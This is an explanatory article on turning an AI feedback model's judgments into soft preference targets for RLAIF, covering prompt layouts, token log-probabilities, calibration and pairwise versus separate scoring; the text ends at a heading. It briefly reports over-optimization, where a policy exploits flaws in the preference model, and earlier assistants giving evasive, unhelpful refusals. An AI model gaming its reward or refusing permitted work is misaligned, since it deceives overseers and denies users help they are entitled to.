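# Turning an AI Labeler's Judgments into Soft Preference Targets

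## From an AI's choice to a training target

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way of training a chat model in which another AI model, rather than a person, judges which of two responses is better. That judgment must be converted into a number for training. The simplest conversion assigns 1 to the preferred response and 0 to the other. A soft preference target keeps some of the judge's uncertainty and can be any value in between, such as 0.75. The conversion affects how strongly the finished system rewards one kind of answer over another.

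A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" might get 0.4 and "sofa" 0.05. Software usually handles these probabilities as their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, so 0.4 becomes −0.92 and 0.05 becomes −3.00. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-probabilities.

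Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

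Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the techniques that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a variation on it. Lambert divides RLHF into three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses and fit a second model to them, then optimize the first model against the second one's ratings. People compare responses instead of writing them because it is often much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book.

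RLAIF uses an AI instead of people to compare responses, and much of its appeal is that this is cheaper. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the same textbook, estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He also says that, as a rule of thumb, human labels are high-noise and low-bias, while AI labels are low-noise and high-bias. If that is right, buying more AI labels doesn't help much with their bias, because more comparisons don't remove mistakes that the labeler makes consistently.

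### Where the method comes from

The term RLAIF dates from December 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. A language model, called the feedback model, labeled 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness, one pair for each prompt in a collection meant to provoke bad behavior. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of those prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. The training data also included 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. AI labeled about 57% of all the comparisons, including all of those about harm.

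Before this stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, then criticized and revised its answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions. For the comparisons, they wrote 16 principles for what counts as a better answer and drew one at random for each pair of answers.

Because the preference data mixed human and AI labels, the paper left open how well AI labels would work if they replaced human ones entirely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used an off-the-shelf model, not specially trained for the job, as the labeler and fitted their preference models to soft labels.

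When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, and that Claude itself still uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic didn't say what numbers it turns the rankings into. Lambert reports that with earlier models, developers could check which of the tokens "A" and "B" had the higher probability, but now they more commonly let a model explain its reasoning before it picks. The 2022 and 2023 papers therefore describe the best-documented versions of the pipeline, but large developers may not use those versions today.

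### One pair through the pipeline

In one example from Bai and colleagues' paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The paper also includes two responses that decline the request, but it never presents them side by side. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

Reply (A) refuses and explains why. It opens with "Hacking into your neighbor's wifi is an invasion of their privacy", strongly advises against hacking and mentions legal trouble. Reply (B) is only "I can't answer that".

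Neither reply helps anyone break into anything, so they are nearly tied on harm alone. A judge who leans toward (A) is probably giving some credit for the explanation. Bai and colleagues wanted explanations to count, because their earlier assistants had produced many evasive refusals, which they regarded as completely harmless but opaque and unhelpful.

The policy, which is the model in training, receives the request and writes both replies in the pair. In *Constitutional AI*, the model that wrote the pairs was also the starting point for the later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that this helped, because the preference model then trains on the kind of text it will score, at least early in that stage.

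The feedback model then receives a prompt containing the conversation, a principle and the two replies laid out as a multiple-choice question. It chooses one of the options, here (A).

The developer can now record the AI's choice as a hard label or a soft label. A hard label is 1 if the AI chose (A) and 0 if it chose (B). To make a soft label, the developer converts the log-probabilities of the two options back to probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the results are 0.55 for (A) and 0.45 for (B), the target for this pair, which is the number the next model will learn to predict, is 0.55. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels partly because they were easy to implement and partly because they carry more information than a 1 or 0.

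That next model is the preference model, which many authors call the reward model. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single score. Nobody tells it what the score of reply (A) ought to be. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them, the score gap, predicts the target. The standard link between the two, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, is

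P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the score of (A) minus the score of (B). A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. The principle never reaches the preference model, and neither does any doubt the feedback model may have had, unless the target carries it. Lee and colleagues describe the step as a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs.

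The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to many prompts (about 1.28 million in *Constitutional AI*, adding up the sets the paper lists), the preference model scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards, making high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text that exploits flaws in the preference model, so the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. This is called over-optimization.

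### Why 0.55 and 0.99 are different instructions

In the same example, the feedback model could first write out its reasoning about the two replies, known as a chain of thought. It might write that both replies refuse, but (A) also tells the user why, so (A) is better. The verdict is still (A), but the probability of (A) is now 0.99 because the model has already written that (A) is better just before answering.

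Inverting the formula above gives the score gap that matches a target p, which is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is 0.20 for a target of 0.55 and 4.60 for a target of 0.99, about 23 times as large. A hard label of 1 has no finite log-odds, so training on a pair with this label alone would always push its two scores further apart.

Two targets that both favor (A) can have opposite effects on the preference model. Suppose that partway through training, the model scores (A) higher by 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. A target of 0.55 would shrink that gap, while a target of 0.99 would widen it. A table of verdicts would list both judgments as (A).

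The size of the reward gap also affects how far the policy moves. With a gap of 0.20, explaining a refusal earns slightly more reward than refusing flatly, and the KL penalty may keep the policy roughly where it started. A gap of 4.60 can outweigh the penalty on a much larger change. That change is justified only if the preference for (A) is really that strong, and the feedback model's output of 0.99 doesn't establish that.

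One crude remedy is clamping, which moves any probability outside a fixed range to the nearest end. Bai and colleagues settled on a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for labels made with written reasoning, so 0.99 becomes 0.60 and 0.55 stays the same.

### Accuracy, calibration and two ways to score them

The usual measure of an AI labeler is accuracy, the share of pairs on which its choice matches a human's. Lee and colleagues compute it by first rounding the soft label, so that 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 1 against 0. This is a sensible way to check whether the labeler picks the right reply, but it treats 0.55 and 0.99 the same, because both round to 1.

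A labeler is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its judgments are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. There is no answer key for which of two refusals is better, so for preference labels "correct" generally means agreeing with human raters. Raters disagree among themselves, so a labeler can be well calibrated to one group and badly calibrated to another.

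Expected calibration error summarizes this in one number. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average distance between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose a labeler handles 100 pairs. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.90, but it is right on only 45, or 75%, a distance of 0.15. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.60 and it is right on 24, or 60%, a distance of 0. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

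The calibration error depends on how one draws the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A useless labeler can also score well, since one that answers 0.5 for every pair and is right half the time has an error of zero.

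The Brier score catches that labeler. It is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Kadavath and colleagues use it because it combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a feedback model backs its chosen reply with probabilities of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.99 on three pairs, and human raters agree with the first two choices and reject the third:

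| Probability given to the chosen reply | Human raters agree? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | yes (1) | 0.2025 |
| 0.80 | yes (1) | 0.0400 |
| 0.99 | no (0) | 0.9801 |

The mean is 0.41. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so this labeler does worse than that even though it is right on two of the three pairs. Most of the error comes from the one confident miss. If the third probability had been 0.60, with the same wrong verdict, the mean would have been 0.20.

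Anyone who builds such a pipeline has to settle, more or less in this order:

- how to word the question, and which reply to show first, since some models have a position bias, a tendency to favor a reply because of where it stands in the prompt;
- which token probabilities to read, and how to combine them into one target;
- whether the feedback model writes out its reasoning before the verdict;
- whose judgments to check the probabilities against;
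- whether to fit the preference model to soft or hard labels;
- whether to clamp, and how tightly;
- how far to push the policy against the score that comes out.

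## How the question is put to the feedback model

Bai and colleagues wrote the question as a short document that stops just before the answer. Filled in with the wifi pair, it has these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Content for the wifi pair |
|---|---|
| Opening | "Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:" |
| Conversation | The user's request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi |
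| Principle | For example, an instruction to pick the less harmful response, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give |
| Options | The word "Options:", then (A) with the refusal that gives reasons and (B) with "I can't answer that" |
| Ending | "The answer is:" |

When the prompt lists two lettered options and ends with "The answer is:", the feedback model will most likely continue with one of the two letters, so most of the uncertainty is about which one.

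This layout suits a model that only continues text, and Bai and colleagues mostly used pretrained models with no assistant training as labelers. They don't directly explain that choice. The closest they come is saying they expected fairly well-calibrated probabilities because the answers were multiple-choice. When they wanted written reasoning before the verdict, they switched to a model already trained with RLHF for helpfulness, since such models typically wrote better reasoning, and rewrote the prompt as a conversation.

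A pretrained model could still continue the document in unhelpful ways, such as by commenting on the conversation. The researchers therefore put several solved examples before the real question (few-shot prompting). Each example used the same layout and had its own prewritten conversation, two replies, and randomly drawn principle. The examples make it clear that a letter should follow the last line. Because the principle varies between examples, the examples may also make the model more responsive to it, though the paper doesn't test that.

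The paper has some evidence that examples helped these models. In the earlier stage, where a model criticized and revised its own answers, it sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, and identically formatted examples fixed this. The researchers also tested whether models could tell harmful assistant behavior from ethical behavior in 254 conversations that two people had each placed at the same extreme of a harm scale. On this test, few-shot prompts did significantly better than prompts without examples.

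### Sixteen principles, one per pair

Bai and colleagues' 16 principles overlap a good deal. Most mention harm or ethics, and some add politeness or friendliness. One calls for the more family-friendly response, and another for the response that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. Three steer the model away from responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. The researchers tried this wording because assistants trained too long against the preference model became harsh, or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Judging by the responses they read, they thought the rewording helped.

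The wording of the principle could matter a lot when two replies are close. Suppose the feedback model gives reply (A) a probability of 0.50 under a principle about harm alone, because neither reply is harmful. Under a principle about being thoughtful and cordial, it gives (A) 0.70, because (B) is curt. Under a principle that penalizes preaching, it gives (A) 0.45, because (A) lectures a little. The mean of the three is 0.55.

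Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each pair, so the recorded target would be one of those three numbers and never the mean. The averaging happens later, when the preference model trains on many pairs. The usual loss for a target t and a predicted probability q is

loss = −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q).

For a fixed q, the loss is linear in t, so averaging it over several targets gives the same result as computing it once for the average target. Training on many pairs like this one under different principles pulls the preference model's prediction toward 0.55.

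With 182,831 pairs and 16 principles, the feedback model used each principle to label about 11,400 pairs. A developer could instead have the model judge every pair under all 16 principles and average the answers, which would remove the noise from sampling principles but take about 2.9 million queries.

Averaging across principles limits the damage from any one that is badly worded. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, a single principle out of 16 can move the mean target by at most 1/16, or about 0.06. If the same principle were used for every pair, its flaws would affect every label in full. Averaging does not remove biases that the feedback model shows under every principle, such as favoring longer replies.

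Bai and colleagues report that sampling principles made the preference model's behavior "notably more robust" than using one principle throughout, but they call this a qualitative finding and give no figures. In the critique-and-revision stage, they did test different numbers of principles and found no significant effect on the revised answers' harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they didn't quantify that either. The case for many principles therefore rests mostly on the argument above and on the researchers' impressions.

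### Preambles, exemplars and the size of the labeler

Lee and colleagues built their prompt from four parts: a preamble that introduces the task, optional solved examples (exemplars), the text and two responses to label, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The model answers with 1 or 2. Their labelers were versions of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. They used one preamble per task and didn't rotate principles.

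The harmlessness preamble reverses the question by telling the model to choose "the most harmful response". The "preferred" response is then the one to avoid, so the probabilities must be flipped before training. If the model gives response (A) a 0.45 probability of being more harmful, the target for (A) is 0.55.

Whether the question asks for the more or the less harmful response may matter for people too. In an earlier project, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response at each step of a conversation, and they later suspected that this was one reason their assistants became evasive. A flat refusal like (B) is never the more harmful option, so it always counts as the better response.

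Lee and colleagues tested two preambles. The "base" version only asks which response is better. The "detailed" version resembles the instructions that human raters get, and for summaries it defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They combined each with different numbers of exemplars and measured how often the labeler agreed with human preferences:

| Preamble | Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
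|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons and has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The differences between rows are probably more reliable than that because the same comparisons were used for every prompt, but I wouldn't treat a half-point difference as meaningful.

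The detailed preamble gained 1.3 points on summaries and made little difference elsewhere. Lee and colleagues think summaries are harder to judge, so instructions help more there.

Exemplars helped only with harmlessness, where two of them raised the base prompt's score by 2.7 points (the paper's text gives 1.7, which doesn't match its table). The reversed question may be the reason, though the paper doesn't test this. In one exemplar, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the response that explains how is marked "preferred". Without an example like that, a model could easily get confused about which response to name.

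The drop from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight exemplars is by far the largest effect in the table. The researchers confirmed that the prompts fit into the model's context window, so truncation doesn't explain the drop. To check whether they had chosen bad exemplars, they also tried ten randomly selected ones, one at a time, with the base preamble. The best of these reached 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar. Because each of these prompts had only one exemplar, the check does little to explain why eight did so much worse. The researchers guess that the model already understood the task and the exemplars distracted it.

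Bai and colleagues did find that examples helped, but their labelers were pretrained models that needed to pick up the format, while PaLM 2 could follow a written instruction. Current labelers are more like PaLM 2. Still, these are 2023 results from one model family, and a developer using a 2026 model would have to rerun the test.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the labeling prompt affects the policy produced by reinforcement learning. They trained one summarization policy on labels from the base prompt without exemplars (76.1% agreement) and another on labels from the detailed prompt with written reasoning (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Yet the preference model trained on the base labels was more accurate on held-out human preferences, at 77.9% against 74.2%. With only two policies, and prompts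 that differed in two ways, it's hard to tell what caused these differences.

The choice of labeler affected agreement with humans more than most of the prompt's wording did. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large version of PaLM 2, 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. Position bias, which was much worse in the extra-small model, probably accounts for part of the gap. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that human raters agree with each other on 73–77% of the pairs in this dataset, but they kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, so the labeler's task may have been easier.

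Bai and colleagues also found that larger models did better on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written. Some of these, much like the wifi pair, set an evasive reply against a harmless and helpful one. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

A weak labeler can still be useful. A policy trained on the extra-small model's labels beat the starting model in 68% of human comparisons, compared with 71% for a policy trained on the large model's labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the labeler runs only once per pair and plays no part in the reinforcement learning, so a larger one is often affordable.

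### One choice or two scores

Both prompts above are pairwise, meaning the model compares two responses and picks one. The alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the model rates each response separately, say from 0 to 100, and the response with the higher score wins.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests separate scoring against direct comparison on 7,000 pairs of responses, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. Landesberg took the prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used reference scores released with the data as the standard of quality. When the judge scored the responses separately, it gave both the same score on 59.8% of the pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie on only 3.9%.

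Landesberg measured how useful the judgments were by their recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge's picks achieve. Recovery is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks the better response. Scoring the responses separately gave a recovery of 21.1%, while comparing them directly gave 61.2%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to spot.

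When the judge, GPT-5, compared tied responses directly, it could usually tell them apart. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores favored one response. In direct comparisons of these pairs, GPT-5 chose a response 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the two responses were close in quality and 94.1% when they were far apart.

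Part of the problem is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 101-point scale. A finer scale may not help much. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave both responses the same score on 17% of the pairs in a standard benchmark when it used a 9-point scale, and on 20% when it used a 99-point scale. The finer scale did reduce ties for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, from 35% to 24%.

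When two scores tie, the developer has to put something in the training data. There are a few options:

- **Record 0.5.** This is a real instruction to the preference model, because it pulls the two scores together.
- **Flip a coin for a hard label.** The average target is still 0.5, but with a lot of added noise.
- **Drop the pair.** At a tie rate of 60% this discards most of the data, and what remains is mainly the clear cases.

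Scoring each reply separately can weaken the targets by producing ties. Suppose a judge that compares replies directly would give the better reply a probability of 0.80 on some type of pair, and separate scoring turns 60% of those pairs into ties at 0.5. The average target drops to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. The corresponding reward difference falls by about two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.49.

If a judge scores both refusals in the wifi pair 85 out of 100, the scores don't show its slight preference for the one with an explanation. A lettered choice can record that preference as 0.55. Even when separate scores differ, they need a rule to convert them into a target, since scores of 85 and 80 don't determine whether the target should be 0.55 or 0.9.

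Scores also have a more basic mismatch with preference training, which uses only the differences within a pair. In Landesberg's main benchmark, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, so only the 26% between responses to the same prompt could help train a preference model.

### When separate scores do better

The advantage of direct comparison depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of human-labeled preferences. They tried separate scores, a middle option in which the judge sees both responses and scores each, and a direct choice. The figures below are accuracies without written reasoning, with a tie counting as half right:

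| Judge | Separate scores | Both scored in one prompt | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o did best with a direct choice, and the three small models did far worse with it. Prometheus, a model built specifically for judging, did no better than chance. With written reasoning, the small models' direct choices reached 64% to 74%, still below their results with separate scores and no reasoning. Wang and colleagues think comparing two responses takes a more capable judge.

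In an experiment that fits this pattern, Lee and colleagues had the extra-small PaLM 2 rate each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and used the result directly as the reward, with no preference model in between. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained on the same model's pairwise labels. Some or all of this advantage may come from dropping the preference model, whose training data goes out of date as the policy changes.

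Even a strong judge doesn't always gain from comparisons. When Landesberg had GPT-5 choose among four responses, recovery was 68.6% when it compared all six possible pairs and 79.8% when it scored each response separately. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, and the 79.8% is far from the 21.0% that GPT-5 reached with separate scores on four responses in the 5,000-prompt benchmark, so I would put little weight on the exact numbers. The 7,000-pair test is a closer match for RLAIF, where labels are comparisons of two responses.

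Landesberg also cites Jeong and colleagues (2025), who found that pairwise comparisons can amplify the biases of AI judges. This may be because a difference in length or tone stands out more when the two responses appear side by side. In the wifi pair, (A) is both more informative and longer, so a verdict for (A) doesn't show which quality the judge rewarded. A developer who switches to comparisons to avoid ties may therefore get labels that are more decisive but also more biased.

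### Letters, digits and free text

Bai and colleagues labeled the options with letters, and Lee and colleagues used digits. Neither paper reports a comparison of the two, so the size of any effect is unclear, but there are reasons to expect one. The probability of the token "A" depends partly on how common "A" is in that position in general, regardless of the reply. Digits can be confused with other numbers in the prompt. One of Lee and colleagues' exemplars with written reasoning rates each summary on several qualities, with numbers such as 7 and 9, and then ends in "Preferred Summary=1", where the 1 is a label, not a low rating.

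In both prompts, the first response always gets the first symbol, so a model's preference for the token "A" can't be distinguished from a preference for whichever response comes first. To tell these apart, a developer would have to vary the letters and the order independently.

Lee and colleagues mention that the model could answer in free text instead of symbols, such as "The first response is better". Software then has to extract the verdict from the sentence, and the developer loses the model's uncertainty unless they sample many answers.

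A developer can also add a third option for ties, as Landesberg did in the comparison prompt. With soft labels, the developer must then decide how to handle the probability of a tie. If the model gives (A) 0.15, (B) 0.05 and "tie" 0.80, splitting the tie evenly between the replies gives (A) a target of 0.55. Ignoring the tie and rescaling the other two gives 0.75, which greatly overstates the model's preference.

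## Turning the answer into a probability

Suppose the feedback model gets the wifi pair with a principle that rewards courtesy, so it leans toward (A), the refusal that gives reasons. The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B" and 0.20 to all other tokens together. A developer turns this into a target in three steps:

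1. Look up the log-probabilities of the two option tokens, −0.51 for "A" and −1.61 for "B".
2. Exponentiate them, which gives back 0.60 and 0.20.
3. Divide each by their sum, 0.80, which gives 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B).

The target is 0.75. Lee and colleagues apply these steps to the tokens "1" and "2", and Bai and colleagues apply them to the options (A) and (B).

Only the difference between the two log-probabilities affects the result. Here it is 1.10, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.10)) = 0.75. The preference model uses the same formula to turn the gap between two replies' scores into a probability, so if it fits this target exactly, its scores for the two replies differ by 1.10. Anything that distorts the relative probabilities of the two letters therefore also distorts the reward.

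### Probability on the wrong tokens

Dividing by 0.80 discards the 0.20 probability that the model gave to other tokens. That does little harm here, but the discarded share can be much larger. If the model gives "A" 0.03 and "B" 0.01, the target is again 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. It might have started with "Both", to remark that both replies refuse, or with "I", to decline to judge a conversation about hacking. The ratio between the two letters may still reflect a preference in such cases, but it is less trustworthy.

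A developer can catch this by storing the sum next to the target. A sum of 0.04 on a few pairs is a reason to drop those pairs or ask the labeler about them again. If the sum is low on most pairs, the prompt probably needs worked examples or a more explicit ending.

An option can also have several spellings. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. Suppose the 0.60 for "A" consists of 0.25 with the space and 0.35 without, and the 0.20 for "B" consists of 0.15 and 0.05. Software that looks up only the tokens with a space computes 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and software that looks up only the tokens without one computes 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. Adding up the probabilities of all spellings of each option before dividing fixes this and gives 0.75 again. The addition has to happen after exponentiating, because adding log-probabilities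 multiplies the probabilities.

Some answers take more than one token. The string "(A)" may be split into an opening parenthesis, a letter and a closing parenthesis, so its probability is the product of the three token probabilities. The opening parenthesis contributes the same factor to both options and cancels out. If the closing parenthesis is nearly certain after either letter, the target depends almost entirely on the letter probabilities.

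A rating scale from 1 to 10 can produce wrong averages because a tokenizer may split "10" into "1" and "0", so the ratings 1 and 10 both start with the token "1". If a model gives 9 and 10 a probability of 50% each, the average rating should be 9.5, but software that reads the token "1" as a rating of 1 would compute 5. For most of their tests, Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9, on which every rating is a single digit.

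The software may also read the scores at the wrong token. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) study when to trust the verdicts of AI judges. They prompt the judge to write its letter inside double square brackets, but their implementation notes describe reading the scores of "A" and "B" at the first token of the response. A judge that follows the instruction starts with a bracket, so the bare letters would get only leftover probability at that token. The paper doesn't discuss this. The letters' probabilities must have carried some information, because verdicts based on them matched human choices on 74% to 89% of pairs, but reading the scores where the letter actually appears might have worked better.

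The developer can avoid this problem in two easy ways. One is to end the prompt with the opening brackets, so that the next token has to be the letter. "Preferred Response=" does roughly the same in Lee and colleagues' prompt. The other is to let the model write its whole answer and have the software read the probabilities at the position where the letter appears.

### Other ways to read the answer

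The simplest alternative is to keep only the letter the model writes as its verdict. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99 then all become a hard label of 1. Wang and colleagues say that most work with AI judges does this, taking either the most likely token or one sampled token as the judgment.

A developer can recover some of the lost information by sampling the verdict several times and recording the share that favors each reply. For the wifi pair, this share approaches 0.75 as the number of samples grows, but its standard error is 0.19 with five samples and still 0.04 with 100. A single reading of the token probabilities gives the number exactly. The share also depends on the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the 3-to-1 ratio between "A" and "B" becomes about 4.8 to 1, and the share approaches 0.83.

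Badshah and colleagues compared five samples at that temperature with a method based on token probabilities, using two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels, the smaller model's majority vote matched people on 84.3% of pairs, against 73.8% for the probabilities. But the share of samples that agreed was a poor measure of confidence. With the smaller model on MT-Bench, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 41% of the time, against 69% for the probabilities and 50% expected by chance.

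The accuracy gain from voting is odd because, when a judge only names a letter, the majority of its samples should usually match its most likely letter. Perhaps the two methods extracted the answer differently, and the first-token problem hurt only the probabilities. The paper doesn't investigate the cause.

Another option is to have the judge state its confidence as a number. Badshah and colleagues asked judges for a score between 0.0 (a total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty). Across four judges and three benchmarks, a correct verdict got a higher score than an incorrect one only 45% to 50% of the time, so the scores were useless for telling them apart. The scores still had a lower calibration error than the paper's own method in 7 of the 12 cases, though the paper's text suggests the opposite. As with the labeler that always answers 0.5, a low calibration error doesn't make the scores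 informative.

The verdict can also have more grades, such as "much better", "better" and "equal". Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 68.6% with two options, 66.3% with a tie added, and 58.5% with five grades. Adding grades made the model worse at picking the better reply, though this may not hold for larger models.

When a prompt lists many replies and asks for a ranking, one answer can supply targets for several pairs. At each rank, the model gives a probability to every reply it hasn't placed yet. For each pair, Wang and colleagues divide one reply's probability by the sum of both, as in the A/B case, and average the result over the ranks until the model has placed one of the two. With GPT-4o, asking directly for the ranked list was more accurate than having the model write out all the pairwise comparisons first, but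 it also produced the most position bias of the list formats they tested.

### The average rating and the most likely one

If the judge rates each reply separately, the developer can take the judge's most likely rating (the mode) or the average of all ratings weighted by their probabilities (the mean). Lee and colleagues use the mean, rescaled to between −1 and 1, as the reward in the version of their method that has no preference model.

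Suppose a judge rates the two refusals like this:

| Reply | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Most likely rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A), with reasons | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 7.9 |
| (B), "I can't answer that" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

Both replies have the same most likely rating, but (A) has a slightly higher average. One way to get a preference target from the two distributions is to imagine drawing a rating for each reply. (A) gets the higher rating with probability 0.38, (B) with probability 0.23, and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives a target of 0.575. Wang and colleagues test this rule and several others. Their main rule divides the difference between the averages by a measure of how much the two ratings vary. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, it gives a target of 0.56 for this table.

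In their comparison, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four judges, three prompt formats, and prompts with and without written reasoning. The gains were large on RewardBench's reasoning questions when the judge rated replies separately. In this setting, when the judge wrote no reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%.

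Most of the mean's advantage comes from ties, where the judge's most likely rating is the same for both replies. In those cases, the mean picked the right reply 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. When the most likely ratings differed, they were about as accurate as the mean. Subtracting a penalty from the mean when the judge assigned a substantial probability to a low rating raised Llama's accuracy slightly further, from 79.3% to 79.9% across RewardBench.

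When the judge picks between two letters, a probability above 0.5 for "A" also makes "A" the most likely token, so the mean and the mode can't differ in accuracy on a single question. They differed in these tests because Wang and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once with the replies in each order, then combined the two verdicts for the mode and the two probabilities for the mean.

All these figures measure agreement with human labels on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting targets, so it is unknown how much they would improve a finished policy.

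### Labelers that return only a verdict

Token probabilities are always available to a developer who runs the labeler on their own machines, but a company that sells access to a model may not return them. Wang and colleagues used them from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Badshah and colleagues ran open models, and they warn that their method may not work directly with judges available only through a company's interface. What a company returns can differ between its models, so it is worth checking before building a pipeline around a particular labeler.

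An interface may also return only a short list of the most likely tokens. If "A" has a probability of 0.97 and "B" is missing from the list, the developer knows only that "B" is no likelier than the last token listed. If that token has a probability of 0.001, the target is at least about 0.999. The missing value matters little for this pair, but software that treats it as zero sets the target to exactly 1, a hard label that nobody chose.

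Lambert describes having labelers write out their reasoning first as the more common practice now. After that reasoning, the verdict letter's probability is usually close to 0 or 1, which pushes developers toward using the decoded verdict even when probabilities are available.

If the labeler returns only verdicts, the developer can still ask several times, or with the responses in both orders, and average the verdicts. Asking once in each order gives a target of 1, 0.5 or 0.

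### Position bias

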